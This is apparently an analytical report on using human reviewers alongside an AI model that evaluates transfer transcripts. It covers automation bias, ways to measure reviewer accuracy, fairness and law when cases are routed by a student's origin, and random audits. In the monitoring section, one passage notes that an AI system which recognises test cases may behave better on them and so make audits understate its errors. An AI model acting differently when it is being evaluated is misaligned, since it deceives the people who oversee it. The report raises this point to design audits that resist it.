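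Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half of them received ChatGPT-4o's recommendations unchanged, and the others received versions with deliberate errors in three of six cases. The group that received the errors scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the other group, even though consulting the recommendations was optional. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

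Other evidence suggests that experiments can exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work, whereas many of the nine used paid online workers with little stake in the answer. People can also trust a system too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a West Point group with the general public on an identification task, and both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they switched to incorrect advice. A college should therefore measure how often reviewers change correct AI decisions to wrong ones, as well as how often they miss errors.

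### Rare errors, fatigue and unfamiliar material

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's routine screening over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in one session. Radiologists missed a much higher share of the cancers in routine screening, where cancer was rare, than in that session, where half the cases had it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in an artificial baggage-screening task, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate.

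Default routing should reduce this effect, because it gives reviewers segments where errors are common. About one in five international transcripts would contain an error, compared with one in fifty domestic semester transcripts. But errors can still be rare among the individual courses a reviewer checks. If each faulty transcript has one wrong course out of 30, fewer than 1% of the courses on international transcripts are wrong. Transcript review is slower and more deliberate than searching an image, so the size of the effect may differ.

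The evidence on fatigue is less specific. Zhang and colleagues cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, more than three times the usual 50. One case cannot show that fatigue caused the mistake, but psychologists have often found that attention declines during long, repetitive work. The college can check its own records for this decline by comparing reviewers' accuracy early and late in the day. It should assign transcripts in random order during this comparison, because if reviewers leave the hardest ones until last, the difficulty of those transcripts could be mistaken for fatigue.

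Lack of expertise may matter most in routed segments, which contain unfamiliar material by design. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 brain scans. When the AI system raised false alarms, the share of readings that inexperienced readers rated as normal fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 63.3%. The groups were small, and Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant in their much larger collection. Still, a college that sends foreign transcripts to a general evaluator should check that person's accuracy on foreign transcripts.

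Reviewers may also lose expertise if they always work with the model's help. Sánchez describes a Polish study of 19 experienced endoscopists, who look for precancerous growths in the bowel. After AI assistance became routine, the share of their unassisted examinations that found a growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Other changes over the same months could explain the drop. If the effect is real, evaluating some transcripts without the model's answer would help reviewers stay in practice.

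### When review works

Reviewers do well when they can check an answer quickly against something in front of them. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this on a task much like checking a transcript. They asked 2,784 online workers whether figures supposedly extracted by AI matched the tables in company reports on greenhouse gases. The researchers had planted several types of error:

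| Error in the extracted figure | Share caught |
|---|---:|
| Altered digits | 82% |
| A real figure from the wrong row or column | 77% |
| A figure that broke the written rules for what to count | 31% |

The first two resemble a misread grade and a credit value taken from the wrong line. A wrong multiplier is closer to the third, because every number matches the page and only someone who knows the rule will notice the error. At a catch rate of 31%, review would not be worth its cost for any segment at the example university. Specialists should do better than online workers on rules they use every day, but their catch rate needs to be measured.

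Clinical notes provide further evidence that review helps. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts notes from speech, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. In a simulation, editing took 4.5 minutes per note on average. Omissions were harder to find than mistakes because the reader had to notice what was missing. A reviewer who reads only the model's list of courses could miss a dropped course in the same way, so it helps to count the courses on the original and compare the total with the list.

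The type of check matters too. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people overseeing an AI coding agent whose code sometimes contained faults that caused no visible failure. Participants were often highly confident after missing one of these faults. They fixed 12 of 24 when the task immediately followed a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that seeing a failure makes people more careful only briefly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports similar overconfidence among 36 people overseeing a coding agent and attributes the missed faults to generic checks. For transcripts, "find the credit unit in the key" is a better instruction than "check that the evaluation looks right".

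### Measuring residual human error

The most direct measure is a *blind second evaluation*. The college draws a random sample of cases that human reviewers have finished, and a second evaluator decides each one from the transcript alone, without seeing the model's answer or the first reviewer's. An adjudicator settles any disagreements. Hiding the first reviewer's answer matters because people defer to each other as well as to machines. In one experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert.

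Suppose the example university re-evaluates 200 international transcripts and finds that the model was wrong on 44 of them. Reviewers corrected 31 of those errors and missed 13. The residual error is 6.5%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 4% to 11%, and the catch rate is 70%, with an interval of 56% to 82%. The second evaluations would cost $3,600 at $18 each, plus the adjudicator's time. If neither evaluator understands a particular country's grading scale, they may agree on the same wrong answer, so a specialist should do at least some of the second evaluations.

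*Planted cases* measure the catch rate more cheaply. The college takes transcripts with settled reference answers, attaches a plausible wrong evaluation to each, and mixes them into the ordinary review queue. If reviewers correct 70 of 100 planted errors, the interval narrows to 60% to 78%. The reviews cost $1,800, whereas finding 100 natural errors would take about 450 second evaluations. The college also needs to plant cases with right answers attached, to count how many of those answers reviewers change to wrong ones. Its software must keep the decisions on all planted cases out of students' records.

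Planted errors should resemble the model's real ones, or the measured catch rate will be misleading. They should also be spread out over time, because a burst could make reviewers unusually alert. Evans and colleagues spread theirs over nine months so that cancer would not become noticeably more common in the radiologists' work. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, improved detection of rare ones but also increased false alarms. Planting cases is therefore better for measuring reviewers' performance than for improving it. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, it did not improve detection over having two people screen each case.

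When a reviewer gets a planted case wrong, the college should record whether the reviewer gave the same wrong answer as the model. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of trainee doctors, counts a response as automation bias only if it repeats the AI system's wrong suggestion. Repeating the model's answer suggests that the college should change how it displays that answer. A different wrong answer suggests that the reviewer lacks knowledge, so the college should provide training or send such cases to a specialist. To confirm the cause, the college can give the same transcripts to other reviewers without the model's answer and compare the error rates.

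Agreement between reviewers is the weakest of these measures. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), two people who did a blind review of 60 outputs from a language-model system agreed on 83.3% of them, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.36. Agreement is even less informative when both reviewers have seen the model's answer. Beck and colleagues warn that shared suggestions can inflate it, since two reviewers who accept the same mistake are counted as agreeing.

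### Choosing how reviewers work

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability for the result. A college controls the interface and the accountability. The table compares three designs, with illustrative times.

| Design | Main advantage | Time per transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate first, then see the model's answer | The reviewer forms an independent judgement | 30 minutes |
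| Check the model's answer against the transcript | Fast, and good for finding misreadings | 20 minutes |
| Add written reasons to either design | Other staff can examine the decision | 2 minutes more |

Checking takes ten minutes less than evaluating, which saves $6 at $36 an hour. That equals the cost of 2 percentage points of residual error. For international transcripts, evaluating first is therefore better if it raises the catch rate by more than about 9 percentage points, for example from 70% to 80%, without leading reviewers to change more correct answers to wrong ones. However, evaluating first would also lengthen the queue in the busy season.

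Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that people rely less on AI advice when they have to decide before seeing it. The trial by Everett and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between clinicians who answered first (82%) and those who saw the AI system's opinion first (85%). Answering first took 688 seconds a case, or 723 among those who followed the instructions, compared with 631 for seeing the opinion first. But the AI system was better than the clinicians at this task and the researchers planted no errors, so the trial provides little evidence about segments where the model is often wrong. There were also signs that the AI system's opinion leaned towards the clinician's answer when the system had already seen it. A college should therefore run the model before the reviewer answers and keep their answers independent.

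Reviewers can check values against the transcript best when the software shows where it found each one. Longer explanations have a less certain effect. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists diagnoses from GPT-4 in different formats. Step-by-step reasoning raised their accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no AI support. Part of this gain may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often in that format. The benefit was not significant on cases where every format was equally right or wrong. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone.

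Reviewers could be more likely to accept a wrong suggestion when it comes first in a ranked list than when it appears alone. When GPT-4's first choice in a list of five diagnoses was wrong, radiologists followed it 63% to 80% of the time. They followed a wrong single diagnosis, given with little or no explanation, 25% to 31% of the time. Software that proposes course equivalents often ranks them in a list too. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, showed people a model's arguments for both possible answers to a question. This improved accuracy when the model was wrong, but not overall. A matching tool could similarly show evidence against its first choice, such as a missing topic or laboratory.

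Warnings on individual cases may also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians in which half of ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations contained planted errors. Physicians who also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the average of three other models, scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The trial cannot show which of the two additions helped. Nalisnick and colleagues cite studies in which better-calibrated confidence scores did not improve people's decisions, and a green rating on a wrong trimester multiplier could even do harm.

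Written reasons make reviewers more accountable, but they can discourage corrections if only corrections require them. In the study by Beck and colleagues, people who had to type in the right value for each figure they rejected made fewer rejections and missed more errors. The college should therefore ask for a reason whether the reviewer accepts or changes the model's answer. At two minutes each, written reasons for the 1,200 international transcripts would cost $1,440 a year.

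Reviewers can also record their own answers before seeing the model's for only the facts that matter most. For a trimester transcript, the software could require the reviewer to enter the credit unit printed in the key before it displays the model's evaluation, then flag any conflict. Reviewers who caught only 31% of the 40 illustrative multiplier errors would miss about 28. Entering the unit first might take a minute per transcript, or five hours a year for all 300. That time would cost $180, which is less than the cost of a single error.

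## Fairness and law when routing follows a student's origin

International transcripts are 10% of the transcripts the example university receives, but under its original segment rule they are two-thirds of the human queue (1,200 of 1,800). The model can decide a domestic transcript on the day it arrives. With one reviewer, transcripts that join the queue during the ten peak weeks wait about two and a half weeks on average, and the last to arrive wait five weeks. A student from abroad may still be waiting while domestic applicants choose their courses.

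The automated path would end the delay, but on the illustrative figures the model would get 264 international transcripts wrong each year, compared with about 48 after human review. The university therefore has to choose between making these students wait and giving them less reliable decisions, and either choice could look like discrimination.

### Public bodies that used origin to choose whom to check

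For years the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, sorted visa applications with a "streaming tool" that used nationality as one of its inputs. The campaign group Foxglove, quoted in Statewatch's *Threat of legal challenge forces Home Office to abandon racist visa algorithm*, described a fast green lane, a slow yellow lane and a red lane with the closest scrutiny. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI) challenged the tool in court. According to Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), JCWI argued that using nationality was direct race discrimination and that the tool created a feedback loop, in which applicants from "suspect" countries were more likely to be refused and the refusals then justified keeping those countries on the list.

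To see how such a loop works, suppose 5% of applications from each of two countries are invalid. Officials check one country's applications closely and find 80% of the invalid ones, but check the other's lightly and find only 40%. They therefore refuse 4% of applications from the first country and 2% from the second. The records make the first country look twice as risky, although both have the same rate of invalid applications.

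The Home Office suspended the tool on 7 August 2020, before any court had ruled on these arguments. BBC News reports that the Home Office rejected Foxglove's description of the tool as "speedy boarding for white people".

The Dutch tax authorities also used nationality directly. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that a model introduced in 2013 to find incorrect childcare benefit claims treated non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor. Officials used the model's scores to decide which parents to check further. NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022) reports that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found the authorities were, on average, up to twice as likely to select parents of foreign descent for supervisory action.

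The gap was wider for the risk model itself. Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, gives odds ratios of 8.39 for 2014 and 5.74 for 2018. (Odds are the number of people selected divided by the number not selected, so an odds ratio overstates the difference in probability unless selection is rare.) The authorities wrongly accused many parents of fraud and demanded large repayments. Merel Koning of Amnesty said the process had ruined thousands of lives.

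Leaving nationality out does not necessarily prevent this kind of harm. DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, visited some students at home to check that they lived away from their parents. *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (PONT Data&Privacy, 2024) reports that DUO's risk score used only age, type of education and distance from the parents' home, and that DUO never evaluated how well the score worked. Students with a migration background usually lived closer to their parents, so inspectors checked them more often. The education minister apologised (NL Times, *Dutch education agency indirectly discriminated against students with diverse background*, 2024). National statistics later showed that students of non-European descent received more visits even when their risk was low (Erasmus Magazine, *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought*, 2024), so inspectors' own choices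 may have added to the disparity.

### A benefits model with published figures

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has published more detail about a model that looks for fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. The model refers high-risk requests to an official, who approves or declines them. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) compares groups using relative likelihoods, which divide one group's rate by another's. It counts a referral as correct if the official declined the request.

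| Group | Compared with | Relative likelihood of referral | Relative likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| People reporting an illness | People not reporting one | 0.37 | 0.55 |

DWP treats a value outside the range 0.80 to 1.25 as notable. The model referred people aged 55 to 65 far more often than those aged 35 to 44, and referrals of the older group were much less likely to be correct, which suggests that it flagged too many older people. Referrals of non-UK nationals were correct about as often as those of UK nationals, but non-UK nationals were more than twice as likely to be referred. DWP concluded that there was minimal concern about discrimination but promised to retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality.

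The model apparently produces this gap without using nationality. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, says in *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that it examined classified information and was satisfied that neither nationality nor anything similar was a risk factor. Other features must therefore differ between the two groups, but the published figures do not show which ones, or how much of the gap reflects real differences in fraud.

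Too few people answered the optional equality questions from the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) for it to test for differences by race or sex. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes Amnesty's objection that DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination". A college could also be unable to test its routing for discrimination if it does not decide in advance which data it needs and how students can provide them safely.

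### When a queue helps the people in it

Fraud investigators look for reasons to refuse. An honest person they select gets, at best, the same payment a little later. Selection for human review, by contrast, benefits an international student at the example university, because it lowers the chance of a wrong decision from 22% to 4%. This makes default routing easier to defend than the visa or childcare systems, as long as the college has measured the improvement.

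Some students benefit less from review than the average. The model gets 936 of the 1,200 international transcripts right, and those students wait for a review they did not need. Reviewers also remove credit that the model granted wrongly. If half of the model's errors are too generous, review would lower the award for about 108 students. Their records would be more accurate, but they might not feel that the review had helped them.

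The length of the delay also matters. DWP defends its model partly on the grounds that the median delay for requests that officials approved was one day. The example university could not make the same argument about a wait of up to five weeks.

Evaluators can come to treat a queue for difficult documents as a queue for suspicious ones. If they look for forged documents only while reviewing international transcripts, they will find forgeries only there, and the results will seem to confirm that foreign applicants are less honest. The college should run authenticity checks separately, using the same criteria for every transcript.

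A college can avoid a similar feedback loop in its error rates with random audits and reference answers. DWP sends officials a random sample of requests that the model rated low-risk, without telling them the rating or that the model made the referral. If a college counted only the corrections made in the human queue, its comparison of error rates would be misleading, because nobody corrects mistakes on the automated path.

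### Features that stand in for nationality

A *proxy* is a feature that correlates with something else, as a postcode may correlate with ethnicity. The country of a student's previous college is an imperfect proxy for nationality. The international segment would include an American who studied in Germany but not a German transferring from a college in Ohio.

There are good reasons to route transcripts by country. The office knows the country when a transcript arrives, and ignoring it would leave students from some countries with many uncorrected mistakes by the model. The main objection is that country is a crude guide to how hard a transcript is to read. A rule based on country delays students whose transcripts are easy to read, and the delays may fall mainly on particular ethnic groups.

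A better feature describes what makes the document difficult and applies equally to domestic students. One such feature is the credit system. A rule for unfamiliar credit units would send a transcript from Kenyon College, an American college with its own unit, to review and could exempt foreign transcripts whose units the software converts reliably. File type is another, because the illustrative error rate is high for domestic quarter-system scans as well as international ones. Grading scale would be a poor choice because it added only about 3 percentage points to the error rate in the earlier breakdown, so the rule would delay many foreign students for little gain.

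DUO's experience shows that a neutral-sounding feature still needs testing. The table uses DWP's relative likelihood to compare the 1,200 international transcripts with the other 10,800 under four rules at the example university. All figures are illustrative.

| Rule | International transcripts reviewed | Share of the human queue | Likelihood of review relative to other transcripts | International errors remaining |
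|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No human review | 0 | – | – | 264 |
| Trimester, international and illegible to staff | 1,200 | 67% | 18 | 48 |
| Trimester to staff, threshold of 0.88 for the rest | 600 | 33% | 4.5 | 84 |
| Trimester to staff, 0.97 for international, 0.88 for the rest | 900 | 43% | 6.8 | 48 |

The last rule leaves no more errors on international transcripts than sending all of them to staff, and 300 fewer students have to wait. A single threshold of 0.88 produces the smallest gap in review but leaves 36 more errors, because the model's confidence is too high on international transcripts.

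The last rule still treats international transcripts as a separate group. The university could instead recalibrate the scores separately for international and domestic transcripts. The AI is right on only 84% of the 300 international transcripts that originally scored between 0.88 and 0.97, so their corrected scores would average below 0.88. A single threshold for all transcripts could then have roughly the same effect, although the university would still need to know which transcripts are international to correct the scores.

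The last rule in the table sends 2,100 transcripts a year to staff, so without extra reviewers, the students who remain in the queue would wait up to seven and a half weeks.

### Withholding an uncertain prediction or flagging it

*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines a related choice under UK law, in systems where a person makes every final decision with help from a model. Under *selective abstention*, the system withholds an uncertain prediction and the person decides unaided. Under *selective friction*, the system shows the uncertain prediction with a yellow flag meant to make the person slow down and think.

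Both designs measure uncertainty by entropy. If the model gives one of two outcomes a probability of p, the entropy is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when the model assigns one outcome a probability of 1, and it is 1 when the model assigns both outcomes a probability of 0.5. A limit of 0.72 would trigger abstention or a flag for any probability between about 0.2 and 0.8.

Sargeant and colleagues apply the law to two hypothetical uses, consumer loans and predictions of reoffending. They argue that abstention carries the greater legal risk. Models tend to be less certain about people from groups with little training data, so abstention sends more of them to a slower process with less consistent results. Under the Equality Act 2010, this could be *indirect discrimination*, which occurs when a neutral rule puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular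 disadvantage.

An organisation can justify such a rule by showing that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as reducing errors. The organisation has to consider less discriminatory alternatives, including recalibration, separate thresholds for each group and friction.

Friction has risks too. If a prediction in an applicant's favour is flagged as uncertain, a lender might take the flag as a warning and refuse the loan. Sargeant and colleagues cite research in which most human overrides were no better than random or favoured people who were already advantaged. They prefer friction on legal grounds and leave open whether it improves decisions.

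Their preference carries less weight for credit transfer. Nobody can check at the time of a loan decision whether the borrower will default, but a college can compare transcript decisions with reference answers. If it can show that review greatly reduces errors, it has the kind of evidence a justification needs. Friction would also require a person to decide every transcript, at about three times the cost of the example university's segment rule. And reviewers who see a wrong answer often defer to it, even when they have reason to be careful.

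The point about alternatives does carry over, so a British university that routes by country should be able to explain why a narrower feature or a recalibrated score would not work as well. It should also avoid using a student's nationality. *Direct discrimination*, which means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, generally has no justification defence. Section 9 of the Equality Act includes nationality in its definition of race, although DWP's assessment states that nationality is not a protected characteristic.

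UK public authorities also have a duty to consider equality before they adopt a system and while they use it. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased. The claimant did not have to prove bias. A university subject to the duty should therefore measure errors and delays by group before launch, even if a vendor supplies the model.

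### US civil rights law

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination based on race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal financial assistance. Nearly all American colleges receive such assistance, so the law covers their credit-transfer decisions.

Until 24 July 2026, the US Education Department could also act against neutral policies that had unequal effects, or a *disparate impact*. To defend such a policy, a college had to show that the policy was necessary and that no less discriminatory alternative existed. The U.S. Department of Education's *Rescinding Portions of the Department of Education Title VI Regulations* (2026) removed this liability. The department's civil rights office now enforces Title VI only against intentional discrimination and discriminatory harassment, according to Nixon Peabody's *Department of Education ends disparate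 impact enforcement under Title VI* (2026). Private plaintiffs, including students, cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI either, as the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* in 2001.

Default routing for transcripts from foreign colleges is therefore unlikely to breach Title VI merely because it delays more students of one national origin. A rule that used students' citizenship, birthplace or surname would be much riskier, as would a neutral rule that a college adopted to disadvantage foreign applicants. Nixon Peabody notes that data showing that a college consistently used neutral criteria can be its best evidence that it did not intend to discriminate. A dated record of the segment error rates that led to a routing rule would serve this purpose.

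The federal change does not affect state law. The law firm Nixon Peabody lists California, New York, Illinois, Massachusetts and Rhode Island among the states where colleges may still be liable for unequal effects. The firm also expected a court challenge to the federal rule, partly because the department issued it without public consultation, and advised colleges not to treat the law as settled. Colleges must still keep compliance data and give it to the department on request.

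The accreditation rules that take effect in July 2027 will apply to students of any origin. They will require a college to decide on transfer credit before the student makes a nonrefundable commitment, and a backlog of international transcripts could make that hard.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems, apart from the uses it bans. Annex III lists several high-risk uses in education, including determining admission and assessing the level of education a person will receive or be able to access. It does not mention credit transfer, but a system whose credit decisions determine which year of a degree a student can enter is probably covered, because it affects the level of study open to them.

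A tool that only reads transcripts may be exempt. The Act excludes some systems that perform a narrow procedural task, and its recitals give the example of turning unstructured data into structured data. This exemption would be hard to claim for a model that decides which courses count towards a degree, and systems that profile people do not qualify for it.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has postponed the high-risk rules. For the uses in Annex III, including education, they will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review.

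Article 14 will then require providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. A person does not have to check every decision, so a university could use an automated path if trained staff monitored it and had the authority to intervene. Sending 15% of transcripts to human review would not be enough if nobody oversaw the other 85%.

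The amending law also extends the legal basis for processing certain personal data to detect bias, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. Subject to the law's safeguards, this may help a university test whether its routing rules affect ethnic groups differently.

### Decisions made without a person

Data protection law raises the opposite concern. Its rules on automated decisions protect students whose transcripts no person has checked, and at the example university these are mostly domestic students.

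Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A refusal of credit that adds a semester to a degree would probably count as significant, while a change to a spare elective probably would not. A European university should therefore identify its legal basis before it opens an automated path.

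The UK has moved away from this approach. Sargeant and colleagues explain that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally permits significant automated decisions, as long as people are told about them and can make representations, get human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use special categories of data, such as ethnic origin. The country of a student's previous college is probably not special-category data in itself, but a university that tried to infer ethnicity from it could face those limits.

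A decision can still fall under these rules when a person reviews the transcript. In the UK, a decision counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", and it is unclear how much a reviewer has to do. Accepting every suggestion within seconds may not be enough. Sargeant and colleagues recommend recording whether the reviewer agreed with the model and why.

The right to human intervention also adds work. The example university's original rule leaves 10,200 transcripts on the automated path. If students asked for a person to reconsider 5% of them, the human queue would grow by 510 transcripts a year, or 28%.

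### Deadlines, notice and appeals

The university should give every student the same deadline for a decision and hire enough reviewers to meet it. Under the rule that sends 2,100 transcripts to human review, that would take an extra three-quarter-time reviewer during the peak, compared with a half-time one under the original rule. Holding back the automated decisions until the human queue had caught up would make the waiting times equal, but it would delay domestic students' decisions without improving them.

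If some students still wait longer than others, the university can limit the consequences. It could set each student's deposit deadline a fixed number of days after their credit decision, rather than using one date for everyone. If popular courses are filled first come, first served, it could reserve places for students whose transcripts are still under review.

When a person reviews a transcript, the institution should tell the student why and when to expect an answer. "Your transcript uses a credit system that our software does not convert reliably" is more useful and less insulting than "international applicants require additional checks". The institution should tell students on the automated path that software made the decision and how to request human review. Both groups should receive the credit conversion and the reason for each refused course, so that they can spot mistakes.

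Appeals should go to someone who did not make the original decision. The notice should include the appeal procedure and deadline because many students may not know they can appeal, as in the Minnesota survey. A student who has waited five weeks for a first decision should not go to the back of the same queue.

The university should publish error rates and waiting times together. Without human review, the illustrative error rate for international transcripts is 6.7 times the rate for all others. The original segment rule reduces this to about 1.5 times (4% compared with 2.6%), but makes an international transcript 18 times as likely as others to enter the queue. Published alone, the error rates would make the rule look like a clear success for international students, and the waiting times would make it look like discrimination with no benefit. For each group, the university could publish the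 share of transcripts sent to staff, the error rate from random audits, the median wait, and the wait that 90% of students did not exceed.

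## Monitoring both paths and moving segments between them

The example university's routing rule depends on error rates measured before launch. A new model version or a change in the incoming transcripts can make those rates wrong, so the university has to keep measuring them.

### Errors that nobody checks

In this illustration, the original segment rule sends staff 1,800 transcripts a year, which contain 360 of the model's 618 errors. The other 258 errors are among the 10,200 transcripts on the automated path, where the error rate is about 2.5%. If staff check only the human queue, that rate could double without changing any figure they see.

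This is the problem of *selective labels*, in which an earlier decision determines which cases get a correct answer to compare with. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the idea in machine learning to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues. Medical researchers have long studied a similar problem, verification bias, which arises when only some patients get the test that settles their diagnosis.

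Appeals do not reveal most errors. If half of the 258 errors wrongly refuse credit and a tenth of those students appeal, the university would receive about 13 justified appeals a year. That number would probably not change if the model started granting too much credit to another 200 students, because they would have little reason to appeal.

A system that adjusts its own routing can also stop referring cases after a lucky start, as described earlier, which can add a lot of avoidable cost. Saketos and colleagues tested a version of their method that relied on a running average of the model's accuracy. On one set of mathematics questions, its avoidable cost ranged from 11 to 10,658 over 100 runs, and the runs that referred fewer questions to experts generally did worse.

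The remedy is to audit random samples from both paths. For the human queue, the university can use the blind second evaluations described earlier. For the automated path, it could have evaluators check 80 transcripts a month without seeing the model's answer. With one $18 evaluation per transcript, this would cost about $17,300 a year.

A fixed number of audits is easier to staff than a fixed share. Because 60% of transcripts arrive in ten weeks, 80 audits a month would cover about 3% of automated decisions in a peak month and 19% in a quiet one. The university must therefore weight each month's error rate by its volume when it calculates the annual rate.

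The model should not be able to tell which transcripts evaluators will audit. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026), a mathematical study of auditing AI systems, shows that an audit can understate the error rate if the system recognises test cases and behaves better on them. Evaluators can avoid this by sampling from real transcripts after the model has decided on them.

Random checks can also adjust a confidence threshold automatically. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that sends every case below the threshold to a person and spot-checks the rest with a fixed probability. An error found by a spot check raises the threshold, and an error found below the threshold lowers it slightly.

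Suppose the university spot-checks 10% of the cases above the threshold and wants no more than 20% of the model's errors to escape review. Each error found by a spot check represents about 10 errors above the threshold, 9 of which escaped review. The university meets its limit if reviewers find at least 35 errors below the threshold for each one found by a spot check, since about 9 of every 45 errors then escape, or 20%.

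The guarantee requires no assumptions about the quality of the scores, but it does assume that the auditor is always right. It is also weak for small organisations that review cases in batches. The possible gap between the target and the actual share is at least:

largest batch ÷ (spot-check probability × number of model errors so far)

With batches of 720 transcripts in peak weeks and 618 model errors a year, this bound would stay above 100% for more than 11 years. Actual performance could be much better, but the university would be wiser to keep the random checks and let staff decide when to change the threshold.

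### How Pinterest measures rare problems

Pinterest, the image-sharing site, has measured harmful content with daily random samples for over a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) explains that user reports are incomplete, partly because people do not report content they were looking for. The measured share of views going to violating content correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports.

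The system is more likely to select items with more views and higher risk scores, but every item has some chance of selection. A language model labels the selected items. The system then reweights the labels to correct for the uneven selection, so the risk score affects which items are examined but does not bias the result. One daily sample provides estimates by country, age of content and part of the site.

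This design increased the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 compared with sampling by views alone. In a simulation with a badly degraded risk score, the estimates stayed almost unbiased, although the confidence interval became 63% wider. Favouring high scores too strongly also widened the interval, which was 2.9 times as wide with the fourth power of the score as with the score itself.

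A college would gain less because its errors are not as rare. Suppose 1,000 of the example university's 10,200 automated transcripts look risky and have an error rate of 12%, while the rest have a rate of 1.5%. A simple random sample of 960 would include about 94 risky transcripts and 24 errors. If 216 of the 960 were risky instead, staff would have about 37 errors to learn from, but the confidence interval for the overall error rate would be only about 10% narrower.

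Pinterest also checks the labelling. People validate a random part of each day's sample, and the team tests the labelling model against expert answers whenever the model changes. If the weekly figure moves by more than the smallest change the system can reliably detect, the system alerts a member of staff. The team then relabels the same items and sends the most influential ones to experts before accepting that the change is real.

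With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can typically detect a relative change of 5% to 6.5% in the measured level, such as a rise from 1% to 1.065%. By the same kind of calculation, a college that compared two months of 80 audits each could reliably detect only a rise of about 7 percentage points, from 2.5% to more than 9%, so it needs an alarm rule designed for small samples.

### An alarm rule for 80 audits a month

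The simplest rule is to investigate whenever the month's 80 audits contain five or more errors. At the normal error rate of 2.5%, the audits contain two errors on average, and five or more occur by chance in about 5% of months. If the error rate rises to 6%, the rule triggers an investigation in 53% of months, so detection takes 1.9 months on average. During each of those months, the model makes about 30 more errors than usual on the automated path, or over 90 more in a peak month.

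Even if nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. A higher limit makes false alarms rarer but delays the detection of real problems.

A *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, uses evidence from earlier months as well. It keeps a running score that rises with each error and falls slightly with each correct decision, but never drops below zero. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, a paper on monitoring surgeons, gives the amounts for a normal rate θ₀ and a worse rate θ₁:

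change after an error = log(θ₁ ÷ θ₀)

change after a correct decision = log((1 − θ₁) ÷ (1 − θ₀))

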